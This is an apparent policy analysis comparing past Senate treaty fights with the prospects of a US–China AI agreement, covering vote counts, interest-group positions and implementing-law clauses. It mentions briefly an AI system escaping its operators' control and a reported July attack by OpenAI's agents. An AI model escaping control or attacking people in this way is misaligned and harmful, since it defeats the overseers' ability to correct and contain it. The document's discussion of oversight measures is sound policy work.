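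The Obama administration did not make its main effort to ratify UNCLOS until 2012. *Neo-Isolationists Scuttle UNCLOS* (2015) attributes the delay partly to the administration's decision to prioritize health care. By 2012 Democrats held fewer Senate seats, and a presidential election was approaching.

The secretaries of state and defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all testified in favour of the treaty, as did the heads of the Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the American Petroleum Institute. Oil companies wanted secure rights to drill far offshore, while Verizon and AT&T wanted clear rules for laying cables. Environmental groups supported the treaty too.

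Heritage Action (2012) said that it had led the lobbying against the Law of the Sea Treaty. According to Arms Control Association's *Is All Hope LOST for the Law of the Sea Treaty?*, opponents disliked the royalties that companies would pay on some seabed resources and feared environmental lawsuits. Their broadest argument was about sovereignty. In a letter reprinted in The Blaze's *No Backdoor Kyoto Protocol This Year* (2012), 31 Republican senators objected to compulsory dispute settlement and to an international body with power over American activities.

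On July 16 three more Republican senators announced their opposition, bringing the total to 34, just enough to block the treaty. Two of them, Rob Portman and Kelly Ayotte, were possible running mates for presidential candidate Mitt Romney. Roll Call's *Businesses Lose on Sea Treaty to Heritage* (2012) reported suspicions that Romney's campaign had influenced the two, but the campaign and both senators denied it. John Kerry, who chaired the committee, had already put off its vote until after the election. The committee never held that vote, and the United States has still not joined.

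Business groups may have lost because the treaty mattered less to them than to their opponents. Companies could keep operating under rules the United States already followed as customary law, and no deadline forced them to act. Only a week after the Chamber's president testified, its lobbyists told Roll Call that the political climate was not right. Republican senators also had reason to worry about conservative voters. Richard Lugar, the committee's senior Republican and a supporter of the treaty, had lost a primary to a more conservative candidate that May, although the treaty was not the main issue.

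### Comparing the four cases

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Kigali Amendment | New START | Law of the Sea Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Approved 74–26 in 1997 | Approved 69–27 in 2022 | Approved 71–26 in 2010 | No floor vote; 34 senators opposed in 2012 |
| Industry support | Strong | Strong | No regulated industry | Strong |
| Military support | Yes, though four former defense secretaries were opposed | Not a military issue | Strong | Strong |
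| Presidential effort | Strong in 1997 | None from Trump; Biden submitted it | Strong | Late, and in an election year |
| Republican opposition | 26 of 55 | 27 of 48 who voted | 26 of 39 who voted | At least 34 of 47 |
| Side payments and other concessions | 28 conditions | Exemptions in the 2020 law; declaration on China | Plan to spend over $85 billion | Mining terms revised in 1994; no comparable new offer in 2012 |
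| Domestic law first | No | Yes | Not needed | No |
| Cost of staying out | Lost chemical exports | Lost export markets | No inspections in Russia | No new penalty |

Industry supported two of the treaties that were approved and the one that was not, and the military also supported treaties with both outcomes. Neither group's support was enough to secure approval. New START shows that a treaty can pass without industry support, at least when it restricts only the government.

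Each of the three successful treaties had a president who wanted it and offered senators some concession. In 2012, the Law of the Sea Convention had weaker support from the president, who also offered senators less. Its supporters, unlike those of the successful treaties, also could not point to a loss the country would soon suffer by staying out.

The size of each party mattered as well. New START passed with 13 Republican votes because Democrats and their independent allies held 58 Senate seats. In 2012 they held 53. Even if all 13 Republicans who had not joined the opposition to the Law of the Sea Convention had voted for it, it would have received 66 votes, one short of the 67 needed.

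Four cases are too few to measure how much each factor contributed, though they can disprove a general rule, such as that industry support always gets a treaty approved. There are more possible explanations than cases, and some of them affect one another. For example, presidents try harder when they expect to win, and concessions reduce partisan opposition. The cases may also be atypical, because they are well documented and were chosen for their differences. Counting only Senate floor votes would also be misleading, because leaders usually avoid votes they expect to lose.

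The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty gives some reason for caution about how much a president's effort matters. Clinton wanted the treaty and had the support of the Joint Chiefs' chairman, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, after Kyl led a campaign against it. A better study would take every disputed treaty of the past 40 years, including those that never reached a vote, and have researchers rate the support for each without knowing its outcome. Even that sample would be small, because most treaties that go to the Senate are uncontroversial.

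### How an AI treaty would differ

Like the chemical manufacturers, frontier developers have asked for rules and been accused of regulatory capture. But the chemical companies agreed to a ban on something they did not sell, and the refrigerant companies agreed to limit a product they already had replacements for. A limit on AI training would restrict the main way developers improve their products, and they have no obvious substitute to sell. Their support might therefore weaken as the terms became stricter.

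The AI industry is also divided. In 2022 the Chamber of Commerce could tell senators that business was united behind the Kigali Amendment, but chipmakers and venture investors would probably tell them they oppose a broad limit on AI training. Senators who wanted to vote against an AI treaty could then say they were listening to business, which opponents of the Law of the Sea Convention could not easily do.

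The US military has more at stake in AI than it had in chemical weapons. By the early 1980s the Defense Department considered about 90% of its chemical stockpile obsolete, and in 1985 Congress ordered those weapons destroyed, eight years before the United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. Because the Pentagon wants more AI, whereas it no longer wanted those weapons, military leaders would be less likely to endorse a strict limit and more likely to ask for something in return.

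Military AI projects funded this way would have to comply with any limit on training, just as the nuclear spending that helped New START did not let the United States deploy more warheads than the treaty allowed. Supporters could also offer money for inspection equipment, which would benefit defense companies and make the agreement easier to enforce.

Verification is weaker for AI than it was for nuclear missiles, and analysts disagree about how much it could improve. Senators do not always insist on certainty. The chemical weapons treaty won 74 votes even though its supporters and opponents generally agreed that inspectors would miss some hidden weapons. But senators might accept less risk with AI if they thought one secret project could give China a decisive advantage.

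Sceptics will also be able to cite later experience with the chemical convention. By 2003 the State Department believed that China, Iran, Russia and Sudan were breaking its rules, but the United States did not use its right to request a surprise inspection of any of them. American officials argued that an inspection might find nothing and appear to clear the country. An AI treaty could have the same problem if inspectors could visit only sites that intelligence agencies had already identified.

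The Kigali example is more encouraging for supporters of an AI treaty. If Congress first required American developers to accept audits or limits, a treaty with matching terms would cost them little more and would extend the same duties to their Chinese competitors. This advantage would shrink if the treaty went further than the law. Foreign inspections would probably be the hardest requirement to add, since the Kigali Amendment did not require American factories to admit foreign inspectors.

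Passing the domestic law first would also avoid the delay that followed the Chemical Weapons Convention, when Congress tied the implementing bill to a dispute over Iran. But lobbyists would fight over exemptions before negotiations finished, and American negotiators might have to defend those exemptions to China. The USMCA took a middle course, in which changes to the agreement's text and the terms of the implementing law were settled together before Congress voted.

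Democrats will hold at least 55 Senate seats in January 2027. If all 55 supported an AI treaty and every senator voted, the treaty would need 12 of the 45 Republicans, or about 27%. A third of the Republicans who voted on New START supported it. At that rate, 15 would support an AI treaty, giving it 70 votes, but it would fail if four Democrats opposed it.

This arithmetic matters only if the president submits a treaty. Trump has so far opposed joint restraint on AI, and refrigerant manufacturers could not persuade him to send the Senate an agreement that would have increased their exports. If he changed his mind, he might win more Republican votes than a Democratic president could. The Senate approved George W. Bush's 2002 nuclear treaty with Russia 95 to 0, even though the treaty had no verification system of its own.

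## How the groups would line up on three kinds of agreement

The terms of an AI agreement would largely determine who fought over it. A duty to report accidents would threaten almost nobody's business, while a halt would threaten most of the industry's. Three hypothetical agreements between the United States and China cover most of what governments and campaigners have discussed:

- Agreement A (notification) would require each government to warn the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system had escaped its operators' control and could do damage abroad. Neither could let AI begin a major military operation without a human decision. There would be no inspections.
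- Agreement B (inspection) would require developers to report every training run above 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in Anthropic's June proposal. Inspectors from both countries would visit the data centers involved. Developers would also wait 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- Agreement C (halt) would ban the development of superintelligence and cap the compute anyone could use to train a model, as the MIRI draft does. Other countries could join.

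Trump and Xi have already accepted informal versions of both parts of the notification agreement. When they created the incident channel in September, they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). But Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding on military AI will work. A binding text would have to define a "major" operation, which Bessent did not do in his public remarks.

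A president could perhaps conclude the notification agreement without a vote in Congress. But it would work badly unless a law also required American companies to report incidents to the federal government, which might otherwise have no warning to pass on.

### Expected positions

The table gives a forecast of how each group would respond. A position counts as stated only if the group or its leader has publicly taken a view on an international agreement of roughly that kind. "Split" covers groups whose members would probably disagree with one another, as well as single organisations whose support would be conditional.

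| Group | A: notification | B: inspection | C: halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI | Split, inferred | For, inferred | For, stated |
| Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund | For, inferred | For, inferred | Split, inferred |
| Alliance for Secure AI | For, inferred | For, stated | Unknown |
| Anthropic | For, inferred | For, inferred | Split, stated |
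| OpenAI | For, inferred | Split, inferred | Against, inferred |
| Google DeepMind and xAI | For, inferred | For, inferred | Unknown |
| Microsoft and Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Against, inferred |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Unknown | Against, inferred | Against, inferred |
| Open-weight advocates | Unknown | Split, inferred | Against, inferred |
| Nvidia | Unknown | Against, inferred | Against, inferred |
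| Older weapons makers | Unknown | Against, inferred | Against, inferred |
| Anduril | Split, inferred | Against, inferred | Against, inferred |
| Palantir | Unknown | Against, inferred | Against, inferred |
| Heritage Foundation and Foundation for Defense of Democracies | Unknown | Against, inferred | Against, inferred |
| CNAS, RAND, Carnegie and the Institute for Progress | For, inferred | Split, inferred | Unknown |
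| Building trades unions | Unknown | Unknown | Against, inferred |
| American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA | Unknown | For, inferred | For, inferred |
| AFL-CIO, Teamsters and Communications Workers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Only three of the 54 cells are based on stated positions, so a single announcement could overturn many of these forecasts. The forecasts for Google DeepMind and xAI are probably the least certain. They rely on Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk having backed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

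No group seems likely to oppose the notification agreement outright, mainly because it would require little of them. Anduril's position would depend on the wording, since the company could accept a requirement that a human decide to begin a major operation much more easily than a requirement that a human approve every strike. ControlAI might not campaign for the agreement, because the group avoids measures that do not reduce the risk of extinction.

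Inspection and chip tracking account for most of the new opposition to agreement B. Weapons makers would worry about foreigners near classified work, and Nvidia would worry about an international body knowing where its chips are. The 90-day wait would lose the support of Andreessen Horowitz and Palantir but win over the groups that want a ban, since it would slow the process they fear most. The teachers and actors have also signed a declaration against AI that improves itself autonomously. Dropping the inspectors would placate the weapons makers, but senators who expect China to cheat would then have no reason to vote yes.

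A compute cap changes more positions than any other term in agreement C. The building trades have little reason to fight a waiting period but would lose work under a cap. OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits that rise as safety improves, which is hard to reconcile with a halt. Open-weight advocates could accept having to report large training runs, but a low cap would stop them from training the stronger models they want. Amodei has said he would back a verifiable global freeze that included China, so Anthropic might insist that other countries join before the halt took effect.

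Employees of a company that opposed a halt could still support one. In September, employees of several AI companies endorsed Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. They included a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who was not speaking for the company. If such employees testified in favor of a treaty, their employers would find it harder to call the treaty technically naive.

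### The votes from January 2027

Democrats will have 56 votes in the new Senate, their largest majority since 2009, according to *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026). The total includes two senators who caucus with the party but are not members (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). Republicans will have the other 44.

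Democrats had won at least 259 House seats by December 2, with three still undecided (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). One of the three is in Minnesota, where the Democrat led by 324 votes before a recount, and the other two are runoffs in Louisiana on December 12. Republicans will therefore have between 173 and 176 seats.

| Vote | Votes needed if every member votes | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes |
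|---|---|---|
| Senate consent to a treaty | 67 | 11 |
| Ending Senate debate on a bill | 60 | 4 |
| Passing a bill in the House | 218 | None |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 28 to 31 |

Each Senate Democrat who votes against a treaty means it needs one more Republican vote. Fifteen Democrats voted with the building trades on the BAAJA permitting bill. If as many opposed a treaty over a compute cap, it would need 26 of the 44 Republicans, or 59%, a higher share than voted for the Chemical Weapons Convention. If only five opposed a treaty over inspections, it would need 16 Republicans, or 36%, slightly more than the share that voted for New START.

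Greene reported that Democrats disagree about whether to weaken the filibuster. Doing so could remove the need for four Republican votes to end debate on a bill, but it would not change the two-thirds rule for treaties or stop a veto. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) argued that even sweeping changes could therefore be ineffective until Trump leaves office in 2029. Changing the filibuster would matter for an AI agreement only if Trump wanted the implementing law and fewer than four Republican senators joined him, which seems unlikely.

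A veto matters most for domestic laws that Congress might pass before any agreement, such as compulsory audits. If Trump vetoed one, its supporters would need as many senators as a treaty requires, plus about 30 House Republicans. Even a president who supported an agreement might veto the law to implement it, as Clinton did with the chemical weapons bill because of the sanctions in it. But overriding a veto cannot force a president to negotiate an agreement or to ratify a treaty after the Senate has consented.

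On these numbers, the notification agreement would probably win well over 67 votes if Trump submitted it. The inspection agreement might come close to 67 if he campaigned for it, but would be unlikely to reach that number otherwise. A halt would probably fail in this Senate even with his support, unless a serious accident changed many senators' minds first. Trump's position affects these forecasts more than anyone else's because he controls whether a vote happens and could persuade Republican senators to follow him.

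### Bills and letters already in Congress

Congress does not appear to have any bill or resolution to approve or implement an international AI agreement, which is unsurprising because no president has signed such an agreement. The closest thing to a count of supporters in Congress is a letter that Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues sent to Trump before Xi's September visit. They asked for a formal agreement on guardrails and global standards for developing, testing and using frontier models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*), and asked him to consider a mutual pause (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026).

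All 17 were Democrats, a little over a third of the party's senators at the time. If all of them voted for the inspection agreement, supporters would still need 50 more votes. Senators often leave letters unsigned for trivial reasons, so the others may have had no objection to this one. But no Republican signed, which is discouraging because a treaty needs at least 11 Republican votes. Cantwell's support is useful because she is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, which would probably handle part of an implementing law.

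Sanders and Casar's bill is the closest to a halt. Roll Call reported that it would require a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work with the State Department to seek international agreements. The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to modify their own functions. This ban could cover some of the automated research that agreement B would only slow down.

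In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a narrower measure that would work somewhat like a compute cap. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office, presented it as a pause in AI development to keep humanity safe. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed safety legislation. It would also block advanced chip exports to countries without similar protections, which would give China a reason to regulate even without a treaty.

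Bills with support from both parties are more modest. After the July attack by OpenAI's agents, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This power would make the notification agreement more useful, because a warning from the Chinese government about an American model would achieve little if the US government could not shut the model down.

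In the Senate, Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed party leaders in September for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Hawley had also opened an investigation into OpenAI over the July attack. He is an obvious Republican for treaty supporters to approach, but his support for regulating American companies does not mean he would accept Chinese inspectors.

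The parties agree more on keeping technology from China. BillTrack50 (2025) lists three Democrats and three Republicans as sponsors of a Senate resolution supporting limits on sales of advanced chips. In August 2026 two senators introduced a bipartisan package of four bills to tighten export controls, track China's AI capabilities and prevent espionage, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). An agreement that restored chip sales to China could therefore lose votes in both parties.

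Any of these measures that have not passed will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in a friendlier Congress, but the bills will have to go through committee again.

### An implementing law for the inspection agreement

If a president signed agreement B and asked Congress to pass a law to carry it out, each main clause of that law would attract some groups and drive away others.

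Inspectors would need the right to enter data centers and a way to get a warrant if a company refused. Contractors would oppose this, and so might Microsoft and Google, which run computing services for both the Pentagon and civilian customers. These companies would object less if classified machines were kept separate from the ones inspectors could see. Researchers at RAND and the Institute for Progress could help design the checks, and their support would reassure some senators. Contractors would be more satisfied if the president could refuse an inspection on national security grounds, as the chemical weapons law allows. But China would want the same right, and senators who had supported the agreement because of its inspections could then turn against it.

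The next clause would create a register of large chip clusters. A start-up with 64 H100 chips would take about five years to reach the 10²⁵ reporting threshold, so the law could safely exempt clusters of that size. The exemption would remove much of the burden on the smaller companies that Andreessen Horowitz funds.

Nvidia and senators who distrust China would care more about who could read the register. Many of those senators already want to know where exported chips go, so they might support a register kept by the Commerce Department. They would probably turn against it if Washington shared the whole list with Beijing, because that would show China where American computing power is located. As a compromise, Washington could share only the locations of sites large enough to inspect.

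Congress would also have to choose between licensing large training runs and requiring only advance notice. A licensed developer would have to wait for an agency to approve each run, while one that only had to give notice could start after a set period, perhaps 30 days, unless the agency objected. Advance notice would be enough for the reporting part of agreement B, and investors would find it easier to accept. It would not satisfy Sanders and Casar, whose bill would require developers to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it. Anthropic might accept either, since Amodei wants the government to be able to block risky training but has not insisted on approval for every run.

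Overriding state AI laws could win over companies that dislike the licences. A draft bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would override certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A similar clause in the law implementing a treaty would please Google and the donors behind Leading the Future, who want a single set of national rules. It would also anger state attorneys general and make it awkward for Encode to support the treaty, because the clause would weaken state laws Encode had fought for. Limiting the override to rules on training would leave states free to act on chatbots and jobs, and would probably lose fewer allies.

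To deter cheating, a fine would have to exceed the company's gain from the violation divided by the probability of being caught. If a violation would earn a company $3 billion and inspectors had a 60% chance of catching it, the fine would have to exceed $5 billion, or 10% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion. If better inspections raised the chance to 90%, the minimum would fall to about $3.3 billion. Developers that oppose large fines therefore have some reason to accept closer inspection.

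Ban groups would probably want prison sentences too, like the 20-year maximum in Sanders and Casar's bill. These might deter executives, but they could also frighten engineers into hiding mistakes that inspectors need to know about. Limiting prison to deliberate cheating and protecting people who report it would reduce that risk, and the protections would appeal to the AFL-CIO.

The budget would be small compared with the industry's spending. For example, 400 inspectors and engineers at $500,000 each, including equipment and travel, would cost $200 million a year, about 3% of what companies spent on data center construction in July. New money for federal laboratories and inspection equipment could win support from senators whose states received it, as nuclear spending did for New START. Charging developers a fee would save taxpayers money but would lose some of the companies' goodwill. The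 Treasury should collect any fee, so that companies could not threaten to stop paying inspectors they disliked.

Job protections, such as notice of layoffs caused by AI, would give the AFL-CIO and the Teamsters a reason to lobby for the law, and employers with no stake in frontier training a reason to lobby against it. With 56 Democrats, supporters need only four Republicans to end debate, so if the treaty had already passed, they could lose quite a few Republicans over the job provisions and still pass the law. If Congress put the agreement and the job protections in one bill, supporters would need the same four Republicans, but the president could veto the whole agreement over a labor clause.

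The last major clause would decide how the limits apply to the military. Palantir and Anduril would probably stop campaigning against the agreement if the clause exempted the military's use of AI and kept inspectors away from classified work. Exempting the military's training of AI models as well would win over more hawks but could lose the safety groups' support.

Supporters would be unwise to make every concession that gained a vote, because China could copy each exemption. It would be sensible to settle inspections and the military exemption with China first, because those terms affect whether the agreement works, and then bargain at home over fees, penalties and jobs.

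### Coalitions that could win

The notification agreement has the most plausible winning coalition. Trump could present it as completing his talks with Xi, nearly all Democrats would probably support it, and CNAS could help persuade Republicans who worry about an accidental war. If three Democrats opposed it, it would need 14 Republicans. Most of the technology industry could stay neutral.

This coalition could break up if China hid a serious AI accident while the Senate was considering the agreement. Republicans could then reasonably doubt the value of a promise to report accidents. It could also break up if supporters tried to satisfy human rights groups by extending human control to every strike. Anduril would then have a reason to lobby against the agreement, and senators might worry about losing defences that have to act faster than a person can.

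A coalition for the inspection agreement would be broader and more fragile. Anthropic and the safety groups would supply most of the detailed arguments, while the teachers' union could help keep Democrats together. Fifty-two Democrats and 15 Republicans would provide exactly the 67 Senate votes needed. The Republicans would probably be mostly those who want strict chip controls, and in return they might demand an American-run chip register and an exemption for military uses. Trump would also have to want the agreement, most likely because an accident had frightened him or voters.

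Chip sales are the concession most likely to break this coalition. Chinese negotiators could reasonably demand access to American chips in return for slowing down and admitting inspectors. If Trump agreed, he might gain Nvidia's support but lose the Republicans he needed, along with Democrats who have also backed export controls on chips. Losing one senator from a coalition of 67 would defeat the treaty. A promise to relax the controls gradually, after several years of successful inspections, might keep some of these senators.

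### Coalitions that could block

A small coalition around the president currently blocks both inspection and a halt. It includes advisers such as David Sacks and has the support of investors and chipmakers who benefit from its resistance to limits. It does not need 34 senators to block a treaty, because Trump can decline to negotiate one. Roll Call reported that at the United Nations in September, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

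The White House accord helps this coalition by giving senators another safety measure to support. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). If the companies' outside audits seem to work, opponents can argue that a law is unnecessary.

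A serious accident at a company that had passed its audit would do the most to break the coalition around Trump. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, said in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". The July attack was apparently not enough. Xi could also offer something Trump wanted on trade in exchange for limits on AI. Otherwise supporters may have to wait for a new president in January 2029, who might not want an agreement either.

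If a president submitted a treaty, 34 senators could still block it. If the treaty required a halt, those 34 might be 30 Republicans who distrust China and four Democrats who want to protect data center jobs. Heritage could argue that the treaty threatens sovereignty, the building trades could warn about lost work, and Leading the Future could pay for ads about Chinese inspectors. These groups could do this without meeting or agreeing on anything else.

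Replacing the compute cap with a waiting period might break this coalition by removing the building trades' main objection. But that would make the halt resemble the inspection agreement, and ControlAI and its allies would have to decide whether to accept it. If all four Democrats switched, opponents would need four more Republicans. To stop them from finding those votes, supporters could ask China to open a large data center to American inspectors before the Senate voted. A successful visit would show undecided senators that Beijing was willing to accept the most intrusive part of the agreement, though it would not prove that China had no hidden sites.
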